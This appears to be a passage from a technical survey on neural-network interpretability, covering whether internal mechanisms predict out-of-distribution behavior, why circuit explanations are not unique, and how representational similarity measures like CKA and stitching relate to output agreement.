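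Sampling works for large language models, but small disagreements add up over long answers. If two models choose the same next token 99.9% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will write identical 1,000-token answers only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After the first difference, the models are continuing different texts. A useful test therefore has to compare whole answers and define which differences in wording matter.

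### What comparing outputs can deliver

Someone replacing a network in a stable setting can estimate how often the old and new networks disagree by specifying the input distribution, drawing a few thousand fresh inputs from it and counting the inputs on which their outputs differ. This requires only the networks' outputs, so it works even for a model available only through a company's website. If the network is small and has few inputs, like those for collision avoidance, it may also be possible to prove agreement over a bounded region.

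Proving that two networks agree over a continuous domain requires their weights, because any finite set of tests leaves gaps in which an unknown network could do anything. On a finite domain, outputs alone can establish equivalence if someone tests every input. So although the extensional view defines equivalence by outputs, a proof over a continuous domain has to examine how the networks compute them.

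Neither proof nor sampling can currently guarantee that two large models agree on new kinds of input. The bound obtained by sampling doesn't cover inputs that the tested distribution never produces, and proof methods cannot handle models this large. The extensional view still defines agreement between such models, but predicting whether they will agree requires other evidence.

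## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts behavior on new inputs

Because a network's mechanism determines its outputs on all inputs, it is the obvious place to look for evidence about behavior on new ones. But researchers usually test an interpretation by intervening inside the network, not by predicting its outputs on new inputs. Li and colleagues argue that such predictions should count as a test too.

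Other sciences have long relied on tests of this kind. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, recall that in 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 cm long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. The moth was found more than forty years later. Biderman and colleagues add that predicting well is not enough for understanding, since a curve fitted to past results can forecast accurately without explaining anything. Li and colleagues set a lower standard, based on instrumentalism, the philosophical view that a scientific model needs only to predict what people will observe, whether or not the things it mentions are real.

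### Checking an answer from inside the model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's answer to an unusual prompt was right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They chose five tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had described at least in part:

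- Name the person who receives something, as in "Ann and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a book to".
- Say whether a price lies between two limits.
- Name the country that a city is in.
- Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.
- Obey an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

They then changed the prompts in two ways for each task. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol, used the names of Chinese poets, and added "The correct answer is A" as a fifth option in the MMLU questions. The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

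None of the changes altered the task, because whether 8 lies between 5 and 10 doesn't depend on the currency. The experiment therefore tests whether the model still uses its usual procedure when the wording is odd. It includes no case like the counting and nesting rules for brackets.

Two standard methods served as baselines. A confidence score is the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on familiar examples to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. Neither method requires knowing how the model solves the task.

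Counterfactual simulation, one of two methods that Huang and colleagues proposed, uses a causal model of the task. In the task about Ann and Bob, the causal model has a variable for the position, first or second, of the name that appears only once. The researcher uses familiar prompts to find the part of the activations that carries this variable. Suppose a new prompt says that Li Bai and Du Fu were working and that Li Bai decided to give away a book, and the model answers "Du Fu", the second name. The researcher copies that part of the activations from this run into the run on Ann and Bob, where the model would normally answer "Ann". If the copied activations encode "second" as they do on familiar prompts, the answer should change to "Bob". The researcher repeats the swap with several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. As with interchange intervention accuracy, the score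 is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

A high score indicates that the model computed the variable in its usual way on the new prompt, and so probably answered correctly. The check can miss some errors here because the expected value comes from the model's own answer. For example, if the model had wrongly stored "first" in the usual form and answered "Li Bai", every swap could still have succeeded.

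The other method, value probing, needs no swaps once the variable has been located. It trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations, and the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. An activation pattern that falls between "first" and "second" gets a low score.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four variants.

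| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Country, unusual example cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

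Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. On unchanged prompts, value probing beat simulation on three of the five tasks, so many of the signals the probe had learned must have been reliable only on familiar prompts.

A further experiment makes this more convincing. In the country task, each prompt began with two example cities from one country. With Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. With Suriname, the model's accuracy was 72% and the score for confidence dropped to 0.74, but simulation still scored 0.93.

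Simulation brought no clear gain on MMLU. It did slightly worse than confidence on the unchanged questions and only slightly better with the distracting option. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on subjects such as law and algebra share only their multiple-choice format. The causal model covers how the model selects an option, but not how it works out which option is right.

Some early-layer activations predicted correctness poorly, even though swapping them strongly affected the answer. The model probably computes these activations easily whether or not it answers correctly.

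The method has two limits when used to compare two networks. It uses the model's activations on the new prompt, so it checks an answer the model can already give and can't forecast behavior on prompts nobody has written. It also predicts only whether an answer is right, so when two models are both wrong, it can't show whether they give the same answer.

### Reading a network's rule from familiar inputs

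Li and colleagues set a harder test with their 270 bracket networks. They examined each network's activations only on familiar strings, then predicted whether it would follow the counting rule or the nesting rule on 1,000 new strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random seeds and weight decay. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings.

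The networks formed three clusters. Networks in the first followed the counting rule, and 66 of the 270 accepted every new string. Networks in the second leaned towards the nesting rule, but only 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the new strings, and three rejected all of them. The 18 networks in the third accepted exactly the new strings that began with an opening bracket, which matches neither rule.

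These 18 networks can't have used the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because the rule wrongly accepts half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay tends to remove weights that are no longer useful for training. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to go through a first-symbol phase during training. The leftover mechanism had no detectable effect on the answers to familiar strings but determined the answers to new ones, much like the exception in the quus network.

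To predict a network's rule, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads. At the end of a string, each head gives every earlier symbol a weight that determines how much information it takes from that position. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In the familiar string `())(((`, only the third position is a violation, so a head tracks violations on this string if it gives that position either the most weight or the least. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and non-violations.

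Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most new strings had no such head.

The next comparison shows how much the internals add to what a developer already knows. Li and colleagues tried to identify networks in the nesting cluster from their heads, from general attention statistics, or from the training settings alone. The scores mean the same as in the previous table. For the last column, they withheld every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

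| Evidence used | Randomly withheld networks | Withheld training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When networks with the same settings were available for comparison, the settings predicted the rule better than the internals did. When the settings were new, they were almost useless as predictors, while the internals still predicted the rule moderately well. The general statistics, which don't use the idea of nesting, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns. These results are therefore better evidence that activations on familiar inputs contain clues to a network's rule than that researchers had understood how the network works.

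A second experiment used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions, all with the same design and perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so moving either the first or the main auxiliary to the front gives the right question. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the two rules give different results. On sentences like this, the models formed two clusters, one for each rule.

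Li and colleagues looked for a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of 79 models, and about 76% of those 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary on new sentences. Their figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did too. Finding the head therefore raised the chance that a model favored this rule only from about 67%, the rate across all the models, to 76%.

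### When removing a sign strengthens the rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads caused the behavior or only predicted it. They made every head in the bracket networks give equal weight to all earlier symbols, which removes any tracking of violations. If the hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, the networks should have followed it less.

Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the string's last position is a violation and otherwise favor the other positions. Having either type of head was a sign that a network would follow the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns, networks with violation-detecting heads accepted more strings that do not nest. Networks with sign-matching heads accepted fewer, so they followed the nesting rule more closely after the removal. Removing one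 head at a time had a similar but weaker effect.

A head can indicate that a network has learned a rule and still work against that rule, if both result from the same training. For example, a network might accept a string when its score is above 0, and give strings with equal counts a starting score of 1. A detector subtracts 3 when it finds a violation, or only 1.5 if the string is difficult. A head receives the same information and adds 1 as a side effect. A network that only counts has neither the detector nor the head.

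| Network | Most strings that do not nest | Difficult strings that do not nest |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting, with the head | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, reject | 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, accept |
| Nesting, head removed | 1 − 3 = −2, reject | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, reject |
| Counting | 1, accept | 1, accept |

The head appears only in the network that checks nesting, so it is a perfect sign of that rule. But removing it corrects the network's mistakes. Li and colleagues compare such signs to findings in genetics linking red hair to painkiller tolerance. Hair color can help predict the tolerance, but dyeing someone's hair would not change it.

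The reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The two classifications often disagree, since a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on new ones. The question-forming models showed no reversal either, and removing their predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

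Their results also show that removal experiments on familiar inputs can mislead. Making attention uniform lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar inputs by only 0.6 points on average, but it often had large effects on new strings. A researcher who tested only familiar inputs would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, which may be partly because accuracy on familiar inputs varied so little. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but fail on new ones.

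Similar cases occur in larger models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a feature associated with refusing requests that researchers found in a model's activations on chats. The feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

### Predicting a specific failure

Knowing a mechanism can also suggest where a model will fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a limited line width. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads it uses for this attend from one line break to the previous one.

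Gurnee and colleagues examined the same heads on a wider range of text. In records of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to the symbols @@ instead of the previous line break. Programmers' tools use @@ as a marker, and a line count might sensibly restart there. They therefore inserted @@ into ordinary prose without changing the line's length. The heads attended to the symbols as expected, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

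They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. The model had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79, and the line break remained the top prediction with most pairs. A few pairs disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these also looked like code or separators. Pairs that received more attention from the heads tended to change the prediction more, which supports the proposed explanation.

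This prediction is stronger than a correctness score because it specified the input, the type of mistake and the heads responsible. But it is a single case, and the researchers needed examples of code as well as familiar prose to notice the heads' other role. Behavioral testing could also have found the failure. There are only 9,025 pairs of printable keyboard characters, so a program could insert each one. But studying the heads gave the researchers a reason to try inserting characters.

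### Estimating average behavior from the weights

It is sometimes possible to predict outputs from the weights without finding an algorithm that a person could follow. Take a single ReLU whose input z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is exactly:

average of max(0, z) = 1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.399

Someone who instead averaged the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

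Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this idea to whole networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.) Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations in each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It tracks averages, variances and covariances, and more precise versions also track quantities that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

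For networks n units wide, a version of the method can provably reach a given small error with about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLUs gave similar results. At a width of 256 and with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

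The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, such as an output above a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many sample runs would have about a 1% chance of producing even one such event. If none occurred, the 95% upper limit on the probability would be 0.05%, around 300 times the true value.

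In principle, a similar calculation could estimate how often two networks disagree, including on inputs too rare to appear in any practical sample. But the current method has good guarantees only for random weights, and trained weights are far from random. It also needs a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for photographs of streets. Sampling needs only example inputs, and its guarantees don't depend on the weights.

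Wu and colleagues conjecture that analyzing a network's weights can match any other method of estimation, given a record of how training selected those weights. If they are right, it would be possible to estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play. The researchers call the conjecture bold, and no one has shown that it holds for trained networks of any useful size.

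### Comparing the ways to predict

The natural rival to all these methods is to try the network on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, defines behavioral interpretability as the study of a model through its outputs on a finite test set. For the bracket networks, two short strings are enough to distinguish the three rules:

| String | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
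| `)(` | accept | reject | reject |
| `())(` | accept | reject | accept |

Many networks follow a rule only roughly, so a careful tester would use a few dozen strings. Running them would still take a fraction of a second and would identify the rules far more reliably than the attention patterns did.

Internal evidence is therefore most useful when the inputs are missing, when failures are too rare to appear in a sample, or when nobody knows which inputs to try. It is also useful for checking whether a model's answers are right, since running the model only produces the answers. Huang and colleagues' method helps with this check and works on a single model, but only for a task that someone has already analyzed.

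Predicting behavior from correlations across many networks requires less understanding, but a developer needs a collection of similar networks and must know how at least some of them behave on the new inputs. This is practical for small networks, but few organizations could train dozens of large language models for this purpose. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that such correlations weaken when the training settings change.

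The competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct comparison. Participants predict whether a model that solved an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it, using any combination of the model's weights, activations and outputs. In early trials with one model of 8 billion weights, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied by 8 to 10 points between parts of the data, so their ranking could change. The organizers scheduled the final results for December 2026. Like Huang and colleagues' study, the competition covers only whether answers will be right. Because an entry can combine internal and external signals, a winning score would not by itself show that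 knowledge of the mechanism had helped.

A decisive experiment would keep the new kinds of input secret until every team had submitted its predictions. The organizers would train networks that agree on familiar inputs but differ on the secret ones, including some with rare exceptions like the one in the quus network. One team could run the networks on any inputs it thought of but not look inside them. A second team could do the same and also study the weights and activations. A third would see only the training settings and the behavior of other networks trained in similar ways. All three would have the same computing budget and time.

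Each team would predict the networks' outputs, including their mistakes, and the inputs on which each pair of networks would disagree. If the second team did clearly better than the first across many tasks, knowing the mechanism would have helped it predict behavior that testing with the same resources had missed. If the third team did as well as the second, the advantage might come from recognizing common outcomes of training rather than from understanding any particular network. Li and colleagues have released all 270 bracket networks, so a trial could begin with those. A stronger test would need tasks whose alternative rules the teams did not already know.

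## Whether the evidence picks out one mechanism

Researchers must identify a network's mechanism correctly before they can use it to predict the network's outputs. The weights determine every step of the calculation, but an explanation is a simpler account of those steps, and several incompatible accounts may pass the same tests. In that case the internal evidence would not favor one algorithm over another, just as the emeralds observed so far do not favor "green" over "grue".

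A network with four hidden units is enough to show the problem. Its task is XOR, which means answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. It answers yes when this score is above ½:

score = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) + max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

The first two units measure the difference between a and b. The last two count how many inputs are 1 and bring the score back to 0 if both are. Either pair gives the right answers without the other, so "the network compares its inputs" and "the network counts the inputs that are 1" fit the evidence equally well.

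### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common such rival explanations are. They trained networks to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough for a computer to search the possible explanations exhaustively. They used the two usual methods of finding an explanation.

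One route starts by finding circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections that lead from the inputs to the output. The researchers ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the ones that made no errors. They then looked for readings of each remaining circuit. A reading assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit in a way that matches the unit's activations.

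The other route starts with an algorithm, here a logical formula for XOR. The researchers searched for groups of units that could hold the formula's intermediate values and accepted a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

Neither method produced a single explanation. In one network, 85 circuits made no errors, and each could be interpreted in 536 ways on average. The researchers tried only two formulas on this network, and both matched it perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. On another network, they tried every formula up to a fixed depth.

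| | One XOR network | Another XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with no errors | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tried | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that matched perfectly | 2 | 4 |

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because some readings are almost the same. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit. In one, a certain unit computes "P or Q", and in another it computes just "P". Here P is true unless both inputs are 1, and Q is true only if both are 0. P is true whenever Q is, so the two gates give the same value on all four inputs. If readings that give every unit the same values count as one, the 24 shrink to six, which still differ in what some unit computes.

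Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 on the first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction leveled off at about four gates. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

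### Redundancy in language models

Networks built for XOR are a poor guide to language models, but there is a general reason to expect competing mechanisms in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the model that some very different ones must produce nearly the same final activations. If the model's top answer scores well above the alternatives, these small differences don't change the answer.

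Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured redundancy in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The models were given questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested the same replacement on all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

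The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets of the group with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

He and colleagues found a case with much less redundancy. They studied five models with the same design as GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Each model has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and in each model exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer. The pair was unique partly because the researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that passed a chosen threshold. With a stricter threshold, some of the models needed three heads.

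Researchers also disagree about whether rival circuits behave alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that varying the inputs used to find a circuit produced circuits that looked different but were interchangeable, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven reasonable choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible, but given the later one, researchers cannot assume that rival circuits differ only in appearance.

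### Fitting any algorithm to any network

An interchange intervention requires a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In the shapes task, Geiger and colleagues used a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

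- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The map in the proof works much like a lookup table. Because each input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the inputs involved in a swap, determine what the algorithm would output, and return activations that make the network give that output. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm, since the map can supply the algorithm's outputs itself.

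Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps and tested them on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Interchange accuracy was still over 80% on the shapes task, and it reached 100% on the recipient-naming task in Pythia language models with random weights.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. One algorithm for the shapes task copies the first shape and does everything else in a single step. The score for this algorithm stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The map could memorize the swaps when trained on 1,000 of them, but it could not learn a rule even when trained on 1.28 million.

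Restricting the map makes the test more informative. During training, the scores of linear maps followed the language model's accuracy much more closely than the scores of flexible maps did. But restricting the map to linear ones helps only if networks store their variables linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. Even linear maps can be too flexible. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports spurious matches from a rotation followed by an invertible linear change to just two coordinates.

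A better safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on entirely different names, it failed on a model with 410 million random weights but still scored 100% on the trained version. Although new names are only a small change, this test distinguished the two models without any assumption that either stored its variables linearly.

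### Simplified models on new inputs

An explanation can also fail on new inputs even if it describes the network's behavior on familiar inputs almost perfectly. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict which type of bracket should close next in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, so Friedman and colleagues put the simplified activations back into the network and compared its predictions with those of the original network.

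They first simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. Even when these vectors were reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the network needed for new arrangements.

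Another simplification made the network attend only to the position with the highest score. This version matched the original on new arrangements. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was about 75% accurate, it did slightly better. It therefore overestimated the network's accuracy, whereas the first simplification underestimated it.

The gap also appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on other programming languages, although more deeply nested Java caused no clear gap. The gaps were largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified one head, the network kept 75% of its correct predictions of this kind in Java, but as few as 61% in another language.

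Friedman and colleagues used familiar strings to choose which dimensions to keep, and they suggest that including unfamiliar strings might narrow the gap. That would help only with kinds of input that researchers already have.

### Fifty models of a fly's visual system

Even networks with the same wiring and the same task can require different explanations. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its 64 cell types connect as they do in the fly, and training adjusts only 734 numbers, such as the strength of each type of connection. The model's developers released 50 trained versions, which estimate how a scene is moving.

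In real flies, cells called T4 and T5 detect motion. When Dhawan silenced the output of these cells in the 50 networks, 40 networks estimated motion nearly correctly for at most two of eight test clips, and the other ten did so for three to six. The silencing also removed 8 of the 34 cell types that the final estimate directly depends on, so the failures may not all come from the internal circuit.

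Dhawan then kept a core of 21 cell types active and searched for a small group of others that would preserve how T4 and T5 respond to direction. The search succeeded in only 25 of the 50 networks. Dhawan also checked the strength of the responses in six of these 25, and it was about right in only two. An explanation that meets one reasonable standard can therefore fail another, and Dhawan recommends that every claim specify the model, the intervention, how the circuit is divided and the trained network.

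The 50 networks also differ in their outputs. Dhawan tested them on moving stripes whose contrast flipped at each step. Flies respond to such stripes as if the motion were reversed. At one speed, 49 networks output the correct direction for ordinary stripes, but only 25 output the reversed direction for the contrast-flipping ones. It would be useful to know whether a network's circuit predicts its output.

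### Which rivals differ in behavior

Many rival explanations predict the same behavior. Sun and Toneva point out that rewriting an explanation's variables in another basis, or adding a variable that has no effect on the output, produces a new causal model that is just as faithful. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. They suggest that people who want only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. This is a good reply to the objection, provided that the rival explanations also make the same predictions on new inputs.

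Some rivals predict the same outputs but disagree about what is happening inside. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, discuss a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants to swap in the value from a run on 5. There are two ways to do it:

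| Part swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| An equal mixture of the first two units | 3, 2, 1 | 2 · 2 + 1 = 5 |

Both swaps always give the predicted output, although the second unit is always 0 when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues regard a result like that of the second swap as an illusion. Wu and colleagues call it a fact about the network's geometry, and say that a perfect score makes an explanation faithful only for the interventions performed. Because the network returns x for every x, the dispute doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict its outputs, but it does matter to someone who plans to edit the network.

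When more than one mechanism fits the evidence, further interventions can often distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of two units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if either unit is. A alone reproduces the behavior, and so does B alone, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If only A mattered, setting A to 0 would always make the output 0. But when the input is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, which shows that B matters as well.

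Changing the type of intervention can help too. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero and reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, rather than information about the particular city.

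He and colleagues derived a limit on how quickly experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism:

average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted chance of wrongly asserting the claim. Some mechanisms would make the claim false, and D is the average evidence per trial against the one that is hardest to rule out. If one of them would produce the same data as the actual mechanism, D is 0 and no number of trials is enough. D is 0 for their two networks with identical outputs if researchers record only the inputs and outputs. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials.

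They also certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. These results show that claims about mechanisms in fairly large models can be tested, but they don't show that each mechanism is unique. For example, the claim that some set of three heads carries the answer can be true of several sets.

The rivals that matter most for behavior predict different outputs on some input. The two accounts of the four-unit XOR network are rivals of this kind once the inputs can be numbers other than 0 and 1:

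| a, b | Comparing units alone | Counting units alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| 0, 1 | 1, yes | 1, yes | 2, yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| 0, 3 | 3, yes | −1, no | 2, yes |
| 3, 1 | 2, yes | −2, no | 0, no |

Both accounts correctly predict the network's answer on every XOR input. But only the comparing account predicts its answer on the pair (0, 3), and only the counting account predicts its answer on (3, 1), so neither fully explains the network.

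*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends designing interventions for which competing explanations predict different results. The same strategy works with ordinary inputs. If researchers write two explanations as small programs, a verifier can search for an input on which they disagree. Running the original network on that input then rules out at least one of the explanations. The search is usually much easier than comparing two large networks, because the programs are far smaller.

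The search only compares explanations that someone has already proposed, so it could miss an exception like the one in the quus network. The explanations must also cover the new inputs. "Yes if exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0" describes the XOR network correctly on its original task but doesn't specify an output for the pair 0, 3. Researchers would first have to extend the explanation, and comparing and counting are two ways to do it.

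## Whether similar internal representations mean similar outputs

Researchers can compare two networks' internal representations without knowing how either network works. They run both networks on the same inputs, record the activations in a layer of each, and compute how similar the activations are. If a high score on familiar inputs meant that the networks would also agree on new ones, nobody would need to choose between rival explanations. Whether a high score predicts this agreement depends partly on which differences the score ignores.

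### Comparing two sets of activations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks relate the same inputs to one another. For example, a layer with two units might respond to three pictures, and a second network might be the same except that its second unit is three times as active.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 6 |
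| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Subtracting each unit's average puts the first network's cat at (−1, 1), its dog at (−1, −1) and its truck at (2, 0). The similarity K of two pictures is the sum of the products of their centered activations, so K is 0 for the cat and the dog and −2 for the cat and the truck. The same calculation for the second network gives L, which is −8 for the cat and the dog. CKA then compares the two tables of similarities:

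CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all nine ordered pairs, including each picture paired with itself. CKA is 72 / √(40 × 360) = 0.6. Yet dividing the second network's next-layer weights on the tripled unit by 3 makes the two networks' outputs identical for every input.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of centered activations to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining gap. In the example, no rotation or reflection brings the two sets closer. The cat and the dog each stay 2 away from their counterparts, so the squared distance is 8.

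Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers join the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a small connecting layer, and train only that layer. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use this score:

stitching score from A to B = accuracy of the combined network / accuracy of B

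| Method | Changes that leave a perfect score perfect |
|---|---|
| CKA | Shifting, rotating or reflecting the activations, or scaling them all by one factor |
| Procrustes distance | Shifting, rotating or reflecting them, and scaling them all by one factor if researchers first standardize their overall size |
| Linear regression from one network to the other | Any invertible linear change |
| Stitching | Any change that the connecting layer can undo |

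Reordering the units counts as a rotation or reflection, so every method in the table ignores it. Tripling one unit's activation lowers the CKA score but not the linear regression score. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models and found that CKA separated families of models, defined by architecture and training method, more clearly than regression did. A strict method like CKA is therefore good at detecting how a network was made, but some of the differences it detects don't affect the output.

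### When stitching succeeds too easily

A stitched network can work even if the two original networks follow different rules. Suppose network A recognizes stars and moons by shape and network B by position, and the two cues always agree in the data used to train the connecting layer. That layer can learn to turn A's signal for a star's shape into B's signal for a star's position. The combined network will be accurate, even though A and B would disagree if the objects moved.

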